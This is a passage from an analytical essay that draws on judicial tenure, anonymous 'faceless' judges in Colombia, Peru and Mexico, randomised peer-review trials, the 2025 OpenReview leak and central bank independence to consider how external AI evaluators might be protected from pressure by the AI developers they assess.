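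Another reason to limit terms, from Maskin and Tirole, is that replacing officials spreads the risk of a bad appointment. If 70% of officials are good, letting one official make two decisions carries a 30% chance that both are wrong. Using a different official for each decision cuts that chance to 9%, although the average number of right decisions stays the same. But each newcomer has to learn the job, and an embedded AI evaluator may need months to understand a developer's systems.

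Future employers are a bigger problem for evaluators than for judges. A judge who leaves at 70 may not want another job, but a 35-year-old evaluator finishing a single term probably will, and developers are an obvious place to look for one. A single term would protect the evaluator only if it came with a long ban on working for the developer, or with enough pay to make the ban acceptable.

### Threats and sanctions

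American federal judges have about as much job security as any official can have, but people still threaten them. The agency that runs the federal courts reported that "security incidents of significant concern" rose by 57% in the year to September 2025 and were on course to rise again in 2026. *US judges reveal panic buttons, private security in chilling new reports about threats* (Thanawala, 2026) describes two studies based on interviews with dozens of judges, some of whom had varied their routes to work, hired private guards or installed panic buttons at home.

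One judge admitted considering a different ruling to avoid abuse that might endanger the judge's family. The interviews can't show how often this happens, or whether any judge has actually changed a ruling. That judge and some others would describe the pressure only anonymously. They have reason to be afraid. In 2020 a gunman posing as a delivery driver killed the 20-year-old son of federal judge Esther Salas and wounded her husband at the family's home.

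Federal judges also depend on the executive branch for their safety, because the US Marshals Service, which protects them, is part of the Justice Department. In *Growing judicial security risks deserve innovative solutions* (October 2026), the watchdog group CREW urged Congress and the courts to consider structural reforms, especially to the Marshals Service.

Governments can also punish judges they cannot dismiss. Judges of the International Criminal Court serve single nine-year terms, so no government can threaten them with non-renewal. In 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on eight of them over cases concerning Israeli leaders and American forces in Afghanistan. The sanctions froze any American assets the judges had and barred American companies from doing business with them. Nicolas Guillou, a sanctioned French judge, said firms including Amazon and PayPal had closed his accounts.

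Two of the eight joined a majority that rejected an Israeli appeal on 15 December, and the United States sanctioned them three days later, citing that vote. Because it knew how each judge had voted, it could target individuals instead of the whole court. Sanctions could also work against a foreign evaluator who rated an American model as dangerous, or whose report an American administration disliked for some other reason. A permanent contract would not protect the evaluator from the effects of sanctions, such as a bank closing their account.

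### What judges have and AI evaluators lack

Tenure works for judges partly because they don't need the parties' permission to do their job. A court can order a company to produce documents and punish it for refusing, and the company can't quietly withdraw because it expects to lose. METR, by contrast, needs the developer's agreement to do its work. Giving METR's analysts jobs for life would protect them from METR, but the pressure comes from the developer. A closer equivalent of tenure would be a fixed period of access that the developer couldn't cut short.

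Parties also rarely choose their judge. Gordon notes that most American trial courts assign criminal cases at random, whereas a developer usually picks its evaluator. An evaluator with secure tenure could still lose the next contract to someone more agreeable.

The constitution also forbids Congress to cut a federal judge's salary while the judge is in office. Hamilton argued in *The Federalist 79*, which Ballotpedia reproduces, that judges needed financial independence to resist corruption. METR relies on donations, which at least don't come from developers, but a commercial auditor usually depends on fees from the developers it audits. An auditing firm could promise its staff permanent jobs and still go out of business if developers stopped hiring it.

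Finally, a higher court can correct a judge's mistake on appeal without threatening the judge's job, so a legal system can tolerate some bad decisions by judges it can't dismiss. Huber and Gordon note, however, that appeal courts review only a tiny fraction of criminal cases and that defendants can usually challenge a sentence only on narrow legal grounds. Still, a higher court that takes a case can read the evidence the first judge relied on. No comparable body can reopen an AI evaluation. Another evaluator could correct a mistake in METR's November assessment of Anthropic only if Anthropic agreed to show it the same data.

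## What happened when countries hid their judges' identities?

During the 1990s, Peru hid the identities of judges in terrorism cases, and Colombia did so in terrorism and drug cases. It isn't clear that this made the judges safer. Peru's anti-terrorism courts imprisoned hundreds of innocent people, though anonymity was only one of the courts' many flaws. Both countries had abandoned the practice by 1999. El Salvador has since adopted it, and Mexico has written it into its constitution but has not put it into effect.

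Unlike tenure, anonymity is meant to stop people from finding the judge at all, which in the earlier model means lowering exposure, p.

### Colombia's war on judges

In the mid-1980s, Colombian drug lords tried to frighten their government into cancelling its extradition agreements with the United States. *Columbia's Faceless Justice* (Nagle, 2000) describes how they threatened, assaulted or murdered dozens of judges and prosecutors whom they couldn't bribe. *Judges live in fear*, a newspaper report from 1989, says that more than 350 judges and court employees had been killed since 1980. By then, traffickers were threatening to kill ten judges for every suspect the government extradited.

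The violence also made it harder to staff the courts. After gunmen massacred a team of judicial investigators in January 1989, other judges in the region asked to leave, according to the Los Angeles Times (1989). A Justice Ministry official persuaded them to stay until he could find replacements, but said finding them was the hard part.

From 1991, special regional courts in Colombia handled drug and terrorism cases. Their judges sat behind one-way glass and spoke through equipment that distorted their voices. Media Awareness Project's *Colombia's 'Faceless Judges' Fear Revenge As Names Go Public* quotes a magistrate who had questioned the heads of the Cali cartel, Gilberto and Miguel Rodríguez Orejuela, this way.

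### Were Colombia's judges safer?

A critic named Rodriguez told The Christian Science Monitor (*'Faceless' Justice in Drug War Faces Scrutiny in Colombia*) that the protection of judges' identities was "a lie" because everyone knew who the judges were. He said murders of judges peaked in 1989 and 1990 and fell sharply after Pablo Escobar, head of the Medellín cartel, died in 1993. He believed the new courts did not contribute to the decline.

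His dates don't settle whether the courts worked, since a peak just before they opened would also be expected if they had. A larger problem is that Colombia's new constitution banned the extradition of Colombians in 1991, the year the courts opened, which removed the cartels' main reason for attacking judges. Because of the ban and Escobar's death soon afterwards, nobody can say how many lives were saved by hiding judges' identities.

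Anonymity certainly failed to protect at least one judge. In September 1992, gunmen in Medellín killed Myriam Rocío Vélez, a faceless judge handling a murder case against Escobar. Clerks, guards and colleagues have to know who a judge is, and a cartel needs only one of them to reveal the name. Bribing a clerk to do that may well cost less than bribing the judge for a verdict.

The judges' legal protection expired on 30 June 1999, and specialised courts with named judges replaced the regional ones. Some of the judges feared revenge from people they had convicted, and one magistrate said, "We've got reason to be afraid." Hiding a judge's name only until the verdict doesn't protect the judge afterwards, and a judge who expects to lose anonymity one day may let that influence the ruling.

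The danger continued after the old courts ended. The International Commission of Jurists' *Colombia* (2001) counted at least 31 judges, lawyers and prosecutors who had faced threats, intimidation or physical attacks during the year it covered. That figure combines three professions, so it can't show whether naming the judges had made them less safe.

### Peru under Fujimori

Peru's faceless courts arose from both a war and a seizure of power. Two guerrilla groups, the Shining Path and the smaller Túpac Amaru Revolutionary Movement, were fighting the state, and judges who tried their members were obvious targets. On 5 April 1992, President Alberto Fujimori shut down Congress and the courts. According to an abstract from NCJRS (1995), an American criminal justice library, he then decreed broad new definitions of terrorism and treason and set up two systems of faceless courts, one civilian and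 one military.

The judges wore hoods or sat behind one-way mirrors. They didn't sign their judgments, and the codes that replaced their names were secret too.

The Los Angeles Times' *Peru May Free Many Who Deny Terrorist Ties* describes two doctors whom a confessed Shining Path member had named as collaborators. He later retracted the accusation, but four years after their conviction they were still in a prison high in the Andes. Experts thought as many as 700 innocent people were in prison for terrorism. Peru set up a commission to review such cases in 1996. By the time the Los Angeles Times published *Peru Frees 83 Unjustly Jailed for Terrorism*, the government had freed more than 311 people, and human rights groups believed close to 1,000 more innocent people were still in prison. The government eventually freed 502 people on the commission's recommendations.

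Anonymity probably didn't cause most of these errors. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights warned that Peru defined terrorism so loosely that officials could apply the term to almost any violent act, which risked serious miscarriages of justice. The doctors' convictions depended on the word of one accuser, and a named judge working under the same rules might have convicted them too. But secrecy did prevent the public from learning which judges had made the mistakes, or whether a few judges were responsible for most of the 502 cases.

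A high conviction rate wouldn't show that courts with anonymous judges worked, because the rate would rise whether judges convicted more guilty people once they no longer feared for their lives or barely heard the defence and convicted more people, guilty or innocent.

Peru also hid its judges' identities from the guerrillas but not from Fujimori's government, which had just shut down the ordinary courts. In the earlier model, p fell for the guerrillas and stayed close to 1 for Fujimori. A judge who wanted to acquit had to fear the state, though not the Shining Path, and couldn't count on public support because the public didn't know who the judge was.

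Human Rights Watch's *Peru* (1995) notes that Peru's government justified the courts as a "temporary emergency measure". They lasted about five years. Amnesty International's *Government rejects recommendation by UN human rights experts to abolish "faceless judges"* (1996) reports that Congress extended them for one more year in October 1996, less than three months after UN experts had objected. The courts stopped when that extension ran out, so Peru later cited the extension law as the one that had abolished them.

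In 2003 Peru's Constitutional Court ordered a review of the faceless trials. Civilian courts with named judges retried the leaders of both guerrilla groups and convicted them again in 2006. By then the insurgency was largely over, so these trials don't prove that named judges could have coped in 1992.

### What the human rights bodies objected to

*Polay Campos v. Peru* (1997), a UN Human Rights Committee case, concerned Víctor Polay, the leader of the Túpac Amaru movement. In April 1993, faceless judges tried him inside a remote prison and sentenced him to life. His wife complained to the committee, a panel of experts that monitors a treaty on civil and political rights, including the right to a fair trial under Article 14. She said the authorities had later jailed his lawyer just for defending him.

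The committee found that trials by anonymous judges were incompatible with Article 14, mainly because a court must be independent and impartial and be seen to be so. Polay didn't know who was judging him, and because Peru had created these courts specially, they might include serving members of the armed forces. The committee also objected to the exclusion of the public, the obstacles to preparing a defence and the threat to the presumption of innocence. It said that Polay should be released unless Peruvian law allowed a new and fair trial. Peru contested the decision.

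Two years later the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled in *Castillo Petruzzi v. Peru*, which concerned four Chileans whom faceless military judges had convicted of treason. The military court gave the lawyers for two of them only 30 minutes with the file in December 1993. The prosecution filed its indictment on 2 January 1994, the lawyers presented their arguments on 6 January, and the judge imposed life sentences the next day.

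Most of the Inter-American Court's reasoning would apply equally to named judges. The army was fighting the insurgents while its officers judged people accused of helping them, and a government minister appointed the highest military judges, who controlled the promotion of those below. The court considered anonymity only after finding that these tribunals were neither independent nor impartial. It added that defendants couldn't assess the competence of a judge they couldn't identify, and that the law made this worse by not allowing judges to recuse themselves.

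| Objection to Peru's trials | Would naming the judges have met it? |
|---|---|
| Defendants couldn't look for a judge's conflicts of interest | Yes |
| Defendants couldn't assess a judge's competence | Mostly |
| The law barred challenges to judges | No |
| Army officers tried alleged insurgents | No, though defendants would have known which officers |
| Lawyers had almost no time with the file | No |
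| Lawyers couldn't question the police investigators | No |
| Trials excluded the public | No |
| The definition of terrorism was too loose | No |

It is uncertain whether anonymity alone would make an otherwise fair trial unlawful. UN Geneva (2007) summarised the UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment No. 32* (2007) as saying that faceless courts fail the basic standards of a fair trial, but the comment itself is more qualified. It lists anonymity among several common defects of such courts, including secret hearings, threats to lawyers and bans on questioning the police, and condemns courts that operate in those circumstances "with or without faceless judges". It also says that these problems can exist even where an independent authority has verified who the judges are. Designs in which a trusted body holds an overseer's name would have to address this.

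### Losing the right to challenge a judge

In an ordinary court, a party who learns that the judge is a business partner of the other side can ask for a different judge. This right is mainly a way to remove a biased judge before the decision, not to punish bad decisions, and it works only if the party knows the judge's name early enough to look for a connection.

*Los "jueces sin rostro"* (2025), a paper by the Mexican research organisation México Evalúa, quotes the Inter-American Court on the problem that defendants who don't know who is judging them can't find out whether they have grounds to challenge the judge. Peru's anti-terrorism decree also barred such challenges, so even a defendant who recognised an old enemy's voice behind the mirror could not have challenged that judge.

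A court administrator could check a hidden judge for conflicts of interest instead, and would find shareholdings and close relatives. The administrator would be less likely to find an old quarrel or a friendship, which the parties may know about but which isn't recorded in any register.

An AI developer has a weaker claim to this right of challenge than someone facing life in prison. A developer might fairly object to an evaluator who was about to join a competitor. But an evaluator is at least as likely to be biased in the developer's favour, and then only people outside the company have a reason to object. Telling only the developer who the evaluator is therefore gives the right of challenge to the party least likely to use it well.

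Anonymity also made it impossible to compare one judge's decisions over time. The court's average would have hidden a judge who convicted everyone. Peru could have avoided this by publishing a permanent code number for each judge, which would have let outsiders compare the decisions of judge 14 with those of judge 15 without learning either name. Such a record can reveal a judge's identity, for example if judge 14 stops ruling in the week that a known judge falls ill. Outsiders would still have learned much more from it than they did from secret codes and unsigned judgments.

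### The idea returns in Mexico and El Salvador

Mexico's judicial reform of September 2024 replaced appointed judges with elected ones. It also added a constitutional clause allowing the judiciary's administrative body to protect judges' identities in organised crime cases (text in La Jornada, 2024). Reinah (2024), in *Con jueces "sin rostro" Morena aprueba reforma judicial*, reported that the clause was the only change the committee accepted out of 330 proposed there.

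Electing judges makes it hard to keep them anonymous. Candidates' names must be public, so criminal groups can learn them from the ballot. Expansión (2024) pointed out that the law still had to specify how elected judges would be confidentially assigned to cases. In a district with few criminal judges, even a perfect assignment system would leave only a few people who could be hearing a given case.

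In June 2025 President Claudia Sheinbaum sent Congress a bill to put the clause into practice. Ricardo Monreal, who leads the governing party in the lower house, had argued that a faceless court would no longer be an easy target for "plata o plomo", the choice between a bribe and a bullet that Dal Bó and colleagues modelled. México Evalúa replied that no data show faceless judges protect the integrity of courts, and that Mexico had never properly used a 2012 law to protect people involved in criminal trials.

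The bill has stalled. In September 2026 Javier Corral, the governing-party senator who chairs the Senate's justice committee, said talks with Sheinbaum had led to an agreement to halt it. *Con elección judicial, México perdió 60% de jueces en materia civil* (Robles de la Rosa, 2026) and *El Senado escucha, pero a veces no hace caso a nadie* (Calibre800, 2026) both reported the agreement. Corral wants a full rewrite of the code of criminal procedure instead. The constitutional clause remains, so a later bill could revive the plan.

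El Salvador introduced faceless judges in 2022 under a state of emergency that President Nayib Bukele's government declared against gangs and the legislature then renewed month after month. The Due Process of Law Foundation, whose analysis México Evalúa cites, objects that nobody can check whether a hidden judge is qualified or was appointed for proper reasons.

That objection is especially strong in El Salvador. In 2021 Bukele's allies in the legislature removed the constitutional judges of the Supreme Court and forced many older judges to retire. As in Peru, anonymity hides the judges from the gangs and the public but not from the officials who can end their careers.

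### France keeps the names and bans the statistics

France took close to the opposite approach in 2019, when it kept judges' names public but made it a crime to reuse them to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict how judges decide cases. The maximum penalty is five years in prison. Courts can remove a judge's name from a published decision if including it would endanger someone's safety or privacy. A few years before the law, a data project called Supra Legem had published figures suggesting that some French judges rejected migrants' appeals far more often than others.

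A French defendant can therefore still find out who the judge is and object to a conflict of interest. But the ban takes away evidence of biases that appear only across hundreds of cases, such as a judge's harsher treatment of foreigners. France's Constitutional Council upheld the ban, accepting that profiles of individual judges could lead to pressure on them or help litigants steer their cases towards favourable courts.

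The second worry is serious for AI oversight because developers usually choose their own evaluators. A public table of which evaluators raised the fewest alarms would help a developer find an easy review. But large developers learn much of this anyway by working with several evaluators and talking to other companies. A French-style ban would mostly keep the record from regulators and the public, who have no other way to get it.

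## Do reviewers judge better when authors do not know who they are?

Hiding reviewers' names from authors doesn't seem to improve reviews. In randomised trials at medical journals, signed reviews were about as good as anonymous ones or slightly better. But reviewers who signed tended to recommend rejection less often, and requiring a signature probably makes some people refuse to review. It is much less clear whose verdicts were right, because the trials mostly rated how well reviewers wrote their reports.

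In peer review, scientists check each other's papers before a journal or conference accepts them. Usually the author doesn't know who the reviewers are, but the editor who chose them does, so a careless reviewer can still face consequences. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016) describes a journal whose editors routinely score reviews from 1 to 5. ICLR, one of the largest AI conferences, drops reviewers who repeatedly write poor reviews.

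In the earlier model, hiding reviewers' names from authors keeps attribution high, because the editor knows who wrote each review, while keeping exposure to the author low. Peru also hid its judges' names from defendants, but the government knew them and had a strong interest in convictions. An editor usually has much less at stake in any one paper.

### What changes when reviewers sign

In early 1998 the BMJ, a general medical journal, sought two reviewers for each of 125 papers. It chose one at random to be named to the author and kept the other anonymous. *Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews* (van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues, 1999) compared the results. Editors scored the reviews without knowing which reviewers had agreed to be named.

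*The academic impact of Open Science*, a survey of research on openness, also covers a trial by Walsh and colleagues (2000) at the British Journal of Psychiatry. The journal asked 322 of its reviewers to take part, and 245 agreed. Over 18 months it randomly assigned 408 of their reviews to be signed or unsigned.

By the time of a second BMJ trial, all the journal's reviewers signed their reports to authors. *Effect on peer review of telling reviewers* (van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans, 2010) tested the effect of warning some of them that their signed report might also appear on the journal's website. The trial compared two degrees of openness, so it can't show how anonymity affects reviews.

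| | BMJ, 1999 | British Journal of Psychiatry, 2000 | BMJ, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Named to author or anonymous | Named to author or anonymous | Signed report possibly online or for the author only |
| Quality out of 5 | 3.09 named, 3.06 anonymous | 3.35 named, 3.14 anonymous | 3.40 online, 3.36 author only |
| Recommendations | No significant difference | Reject: 18% named, 33% anonymous | No significant difference |
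| Time per review | Similar | 123 minutes named, 99 anonymous | 182 minutes online, 157 author only |
| Refusals | 35% named, 23% anonymous | 24% refused to join the trial or didn't reply | 55%, before reviewers knew their group |

Both journals had decided beforehand that a difference in quality of less than 0.4 points was too small to matter to an editor. The largest difference, at the psychiatry journal, was about half that. When Bruce and colleagues pooled the trials of naming reviewers, they found that naming improved reviews slightly, by the equivalent of about a tenth of a point on the BMJ's scale.

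Naming reviewers had a larger pooled effect on leniency, cutting the odds that they would recommend rejection by 44%. If anonymous reviewers recommended rejecting 40 papers in 100, named reviewers would recommend rejecting about 27. The trials differed a lot on this point, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger. It is also hard to say which group judged the papers more accurately, because named reviewers may have been afraid of offending authors, or anonymous ones may have been too harsh.

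If reviewers who sign their reviews recommend too many papers, an editor can correct for their leniency by accepting fewer papers than they recommend. But the editor can do this only by comparing many reviews, and someone reading a single favourable report on an AI model has nothing to compare it with.

Signing also made reviewers slightly more polite at the psychiatry journal. Raters gave signed reviews 4.51 out of 5 for tone and unsigned reviews 4.27. Both scores are high, so abusive anonymous reviews were probably rare.

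The best evidence on willingness to review comes from the first BMJ trial, where the refusal rate was 12 percentage points higher when the journal asked to name reviewers. That difference was only just statistically significant. The 55% refusal rate in the later trial is higher but weaker evidence, because there was no comparison group for it and reviewers' most common reason for refusing was being too busy.

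It also matters who refuses. The psychiatry journal kept rating reviews by people who had declined to join its trial, and their 57 reviews averaged only 2.78 out of 5. Losing these reviewers might have raised the journal's average review quality. But those who took part may have tried harder because they knew they were in an experiment.

### Errors, and the timing of disclosure

A thorough, polite and well-argued review can still be wrong, and the scale that both journals used doesn't measure accuracy. Van Rooyen and colleagues cite a trial that tested accuracy more directly by having 221 reviewers comment on the same paper, to which the researchers had added mistakes. Reviewers whose names would go to the authors found no more of the mistakes than anonymous reviewers did. This is the closest that peer review research comes to measuring h, the chance in the earlier model that an overseer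 reports a real danger. Naming the reviewers apparently didn't change it much.

The trials provide little evidence about bribes or threats, because authors learned the reviewers' names too late to influence their verdicts. The psychiatry journal told authors the names only after the reviews were in, and the BMJ planned to reveal them when it announced its decision. An author could still hold a grudge against a reviewer afterwards.

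Grudges over signed reviews seem to have caused few problems at the BMJ. The journal asked authors and reviewers to report in confidence any harm from its signing policy, and van Rooyen and colleagues say it received one report in nearly five years. Some people may have kept quiet, and the researchers note that general medicine has a very large pool of reviewers, which makes feuds less likely than in a small field. They urged specialist journals to run their own trials, and AI evaluation is much closer to a small specialist field than to general medicine.

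### Hiding reviewers from each other

At many computer science conferences, reviewers discuss a paper online after submitting their first reviews. Rastogi, Song and colleagues (2024), in *A Randomized Controlled Trial on Anonymizing Reviewers to Each Other*, tested whether reviewers should see each other's names during these discussions. The researchers randomly divided papers and reviewers at the 2022 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence into two conditions, with 289 reviewers in each. Authors never learned the reviewers' names, but the meta-reviewer, who oversees the discussion as an editor would, always knew them.

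Seniority mattered more when reviewers could see each other's names. Among papers with both senior and junior reviewers, the final decision was closest to a senior reviewer's initial score 50% of the time when names were visible and 40% when they were hidden. The trial can't show whether this improved the decisions, since senior reviewers may know more. But a panel meant to provide several independent opinions is less useful if its members defer to the best-known reviewer.

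Hidden reviewers also posted slightly more, at 0.53 posts per reviewer and paper compared with 0.46, though this could be chance. The increase came from senior reviewers. Junior reviewers, whom anonymity might be expected to encourage most, posted about as often in both conditions. Politeness hardly differed, perhaps because the meta-reviewer could see who was being rude either way.

Twelve of the 167 people who answered a survey question said they had experienced dishonest behaviour because reviewers could see each other's names, nearly all at other conferences. A reviewer who is secretly a friend of the author can pass on the other reviewers' names so that the author can pressure them, much as a court clerk could reveal the identity of a faceless judge in Colombia. Hiding reviewers' names from each other prevents such leaks. Rastogi and colleagues report in a later summary, *Anonymizing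 Reviewers to Each Other in Peer Review Discussions*, that computer science conferences have since become more inclined to hide the names.

### The OpenReview leak

In November 2025, reviewers at ICLR lost their anonymity while they could still change their scores. ICLR manages its reviews through OpenReview, a non-profit platform that supported more than 1,300 conferences and workshops that year, according to *A Message from AI Research Leaders* (2025).

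On the morning of 27 November, ICLR's organisers learned of a software bug that let outsiders obtain the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs. An area chair reads a paper's reviews and recommends a decision. OpenReview fixed the bug within about an hour, but somebody had already collected the details of more than 10,000 submissions, 45% of the total, which soon circulated online. The next day the organisers found that someone had posted public comments identifying the reviewers of 600 papers.

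ICLR found that people who were neither authors nor reviewers had harassed and intimidated several reviewers and offered them bribes. It also heard of possible collusion between authors and reviewers. Its later retrospective describes reviewers who felt pressure to change their scores. Some of this may have begun before the public leak, because the organisers received reports that people had known about the bug since 11 November.

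ICLR first stopped reviewers from editing their reviews. It then restored every review and score to its state at the start of the discussion period and gave each paper a new area chair, whose name hadn't leaked. This took about 37 hours from the first warning. The organisers considered starting again with new reviewers but thought this would create an unreasonable amount of work. They banned the person who had spread the names and rejected the papers of ICLR members who had tried to collude or had harassed others.

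When ICLR reset the scores, it discarded any changes that came from threats or bribes, but it also discarded changes that some reviewers had made for good reasons, after an author answered their objections. The new area chairs had to read the old discussions and judge how they would have ended.

Other conferences relied on the threat of penalties. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) warned that anyone who used the leaked names could have their papers rejected and be banned for several years. This may deter researchers who need to publish at those conferences, but it has no effect on outsiders who don't.

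### What the leak can show

The leak is good evidence that people will approach reviewers quickly once they know the names and can still affect the result. Timing limited the risk of influence at ACL Rolling Review, which also used OpenReview, because nearly all its reviews were finished by then. The organisers concluded in their *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* (2025) that only a few very late reviews could have been influenced. Reviewers might still have faced retaliation, but an author had little to gain from bribing them.

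It is much harder to say how well the pressure worked. ICLR gave no figures for how many reviewers received threats or offers, or how many gave in, and the reset erased the scores that might have shown the pressure's effect. The organisers were reassured that papers with similar reviews had about the same chance of acceptance as in earlier years. This suggests the reset didn't distort the conference as a whole, but ICLR decided on 13,763 papers, and a few dozen corrupt decisions wouldn't show in the overall pattern.

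The leak doesn't show that signed reviewing would lead to the same abuse. BMJ reviewers knew that authors would learn their names, so they could choose their words accordingly or decline to review. ICLR's reviewers had written under a promise of anonymity, and then strangers published their names. Some of the harassment may have come from people who enjoyed the chaos and had no interest in any particular paper. Suddenly losing protection is probably worse than never having had it, because people have already taken risks they would otherwise have avoided.

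*Who Pays for Open Review?* (2026) reports that some researchers responded by calling for fully open review. Publishing every reviewer's name would leave none to leak, but doing so before the discussion ended would give every author the opportunity that the leak gave to a few. If the names were published only after the final decision, reviewers would face the milder risk that an author might hold a grudge.

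### Careless, fake and AI-written reviews

Anonymous reviewers can also abuse their position. Van Rooyen and colleagues describe reviewers who delay or block work they disagree with, promote the work of people who think like them, or take ideas and wording from the papers they are judging. An editor who knows the reviewer's name may still not know that the reviewer is a rival of the author. If the author also knew the name, they might spot the rivalry at once and could object.

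The arrangement also fails if the editor is wrong about who the reviewer is. In investigations in 2024 and 2025, OpenReview's staff found 94 reviewer and meta-reviewer profiles that involved fake identities. Dropping a fake reviewer is a weak punishment, because the person behind the profile can create another.

Carelessness has become easier now that reviewers can ask an AI system to write the review. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports that Pangram, a company that sells software for detecting AI text, judged 21% of about 75,800 ICLR reviews to be entirely AI-generated. When Pangram ran its detector on reviews from 2022, it erred about one time in 1,000 in telling fully human reviews from lightly edited ones. Mistakes at that rate couldn't account for the roughly 16,000 reviews it flagged.

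ICLR let reviewers use AI if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. It ran two detectors on every review and told area chairs which reviews both detectors had flagged as entirely AI-generated. The area chairs then judged the quality of those reviews. ICLR could enforce its policy because it knew who had written each review and could remove repeat offenders from its pool, even though authors couldn't identify the reviewers.

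Knowing reviewers' names isn't enough if nobody discovers their violations. In 2026 ICML, another large AI conference, randomly assigned some of its reviewers either to a ban on AI or to a policy that allowed limited use. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban who answered an anonymous survey admitted using AI anyway. In the earlier model's terms, attribution was high but the chance of discovery was low, so the expected penalty was small.

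The choice of policy had almost no effect on scores or final decisions. This doesn't show that AI-written reviews are harmless, because many reviewers ignored the rules and the two groups may have used AI in similar ways. It is also unclear how much anonymity contributes to the problem. A busy reviewer who has to sign their review can also ask an AI system for help, though they may read the result more carefully.

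### Publishing reports without names

Journals can let readers judge the quality of reviews without naming the reviewers. Nature Communications began offering to publish reviewers' reports in 2016 and made publication compulsory in 2022, according to The Scientist's *Transparent Peer Review*. Nature introduced the option in 2020. Since 16 June 2025, it has published the reports and the authors' replies with every newly submitted research article it accepts (Nature, 2025). Reviewers remain anonymous unless they choose otherwise.

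*The effect of publishing peer review reports on referee behavior* (Bravo, Grimaldo and colleagues, 2019) studied five Elsevier journals that made a similar change. Reviewers had to let the journal publish their reports but could choose whether to sign them. The study covered 18,525 reviews written between 2010 and 2017, before and after the change.

Publishing review reports had no significant effect on reviewers' willingness to review, their recommendations or the time they took, once the researchers allowed for a wider decline in reviewers accepting invitations. The share of invited reviewers who accepted fell from 43.6% before publication began to 30.9% afterwards, but the decline may have started earlier, and comparable journals that didn't publish reports saw it too. This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, but the comparison with other journals makes it fairly persuasive.

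Only 8.1% of reviewers chose to sign, and their recommendations were noticeably more favourable. They chose after finishing the review, and a reviewer who has just praised a paper has more reason to want the author to know, so the difference doesn't show that signing made them lenient. For the same reason, an AI evaluator's choice to sign might reveal something about its verdict. If evaluators could choose, readers would probably see many signed all-clears and few signed warnings.

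Nature publishes reviewers' reports only for accepted papers, so if a hostile reviewer persuades the editors to reject a good paper, the public never sees the review. ICLR also publishes the reviews of rejected papers, which lets outsiders look for careless or unfair rejections.

Published reviews can also reveal who wrote them. In *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025), about 35% of the machine-learning researchers who answered a question on this feared being identified if a conference made their reviews public, while about 45% did not. The fear is reasonable, because Wang and Luo (2026) showed in *ECHO* that it is often possible to link an anonymous review to the reviewer's own paper without any leak.

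### What carries over to AI evaluation

Hiding reviewers' names works in peer review partly because there are so many reviewers. ICLR used 18,054 in one year, and an author guessing from the paper's subject alone would usually have to consider hundreds of people. A frontier developer would have to consider only a handful, and it already knows the name of any evaluator it has given inside access.

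Reviewers are also easier to replace than embedded evaluators. When someone refuses to sign their review, a journal can invite someone else, and ICLR could give thousands of papers new area chairs overnight. If a developer threatened an embedded evaluator halfway through a study, there might be nobody else with the right expertise. A refusal rate that is a nuisance for the BMJ could leave an AI model without a competent evaluator.

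AI evaluation also often has no equivalent of a journal editor, who chooses the reviewers, knows their names, receives their reports and makes the decision, all outside the author's control. Without one, keeping evaluators anonymous as peer review does would hide them from the public but not from the developer, as with the unnamed testers in system cards.

The finding most likely to matter for AI is that named reviewers are more lenient, although nobody has tested whether it carries over. Suppose an evaluator would report 90% of dangerous models if its name were hidden, and naming it cut the odds of a warning as much as naming reviewers cut the odds of a recommendation to reject in the pooled trials. It would then report about 83%, so out of 200 dangerous models it would miss 33 instead of 20. A scientist can send a wrongly rejected paper to another journal, but people harmed by a wrongly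 cleared model may have no such remedy.

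## What do central banks show about independence and published votes?

Countries that free their central banks from political control have usually had lower inflation, though it is hard to tell how much of the difference independence caused. Publishing central bankers' discussions has had mixed effects. After members of the US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee learned that the public would eventually read what they said in meetings, they appear to have prepared more thoroughly but disagreed less openly.

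Central bankers are public figures, so no country can keep them anonymous the way journals do with peer reviewers. A central bank can only decide whether and when to publish how each member voted and what each one said.

### Why governments gave up control of interest rates

A central bank sets a country's short-term interest rate. Lower rates can create jobs quickly, but much of the inflation they cause comes later. This tempts politicians to cut rates too far, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia explained in *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* (2026), a ruling on political pressure on the Federal Reserve.

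Even a well-meaning government can end up with too much inflation. Kydland and Prescott (1977) and Barro and Gordon (1983) showed why, and a simplified version with invented numbers gives the idea. Suppose that each percentage point of inflation above what people expect brings a benefit of 4 in extra jobs, and that inflation of π% does damage of π². If people expect e%, the government's score is

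4(π − e) − π²

If people expect no inflation, the government does best by producing 2%, which scores 8 for extra jobs and −4 for the damage inflation does. But people learn to expect 2% and build it into wages and prices. Inflation of 2% then creates no extra jobs and still scores −4 for damage. Cutting inflation to zero would score −8, because inflation below expectations destroys jobs. The government therefore stays at −4, although a believable promise of zero inflation would have left it at 0.

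Rogoff (1985) proposed giving the decision to someone who dislikes inflation more than the government does. A central banker who values each point of surprise inflation at 1 instead of 4 would choose 0.5% inflation, reducing the damage from 4 to 0.25. AI developers face a similar temptation. A company can sincerely promise to hold back a dangerous model, but it will be most tempted to break that promise once the model is ready to sell.

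A central bank's promise to keep inflation low is believable only if the bank will act even when the action is unpopular. Money and Banking's *A Primer on Central Bank Independence* (2015) says that keeping inflation low requires a commitment that will sometimes be "highly unpopular", such as raising rates promptly when inflation rises. Germany's Bundesbank had the strongest reputation for this in Europe. *Strategy and Tactics of Monetary Policy*, from a 1994 conference, suggests that Europe's planned common central bank would probably have copied the Bundesbank's independence even without economic theory to support it.

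### Choosing the goal and choosing the means

In *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?*, Debelle and Fischer (1994) distinguish two kinds of independence. A central bank with goal independence decides what to aim for, while one with instrument independence decides how to get there, mainly by setting interest rates. Debelle and Fischer thought central banks should have only instrument independence. Keeping inflation steadier can make output and jobs less steady, and they wanted elected politicians to decide how much of one kind of stability to give up for the other. A clear goal also gives the public a standard for judging the bank.

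Britain adopted something close to this design in 1997. The finance minister sets the inflation target, currently 2%, and the Bank of England chooses the interest rate. If inflation misses the target by more than a percentage point, the Bank's governor has to explain why in an open letter to the minister, but the minister can't respond by changing the interest rate.

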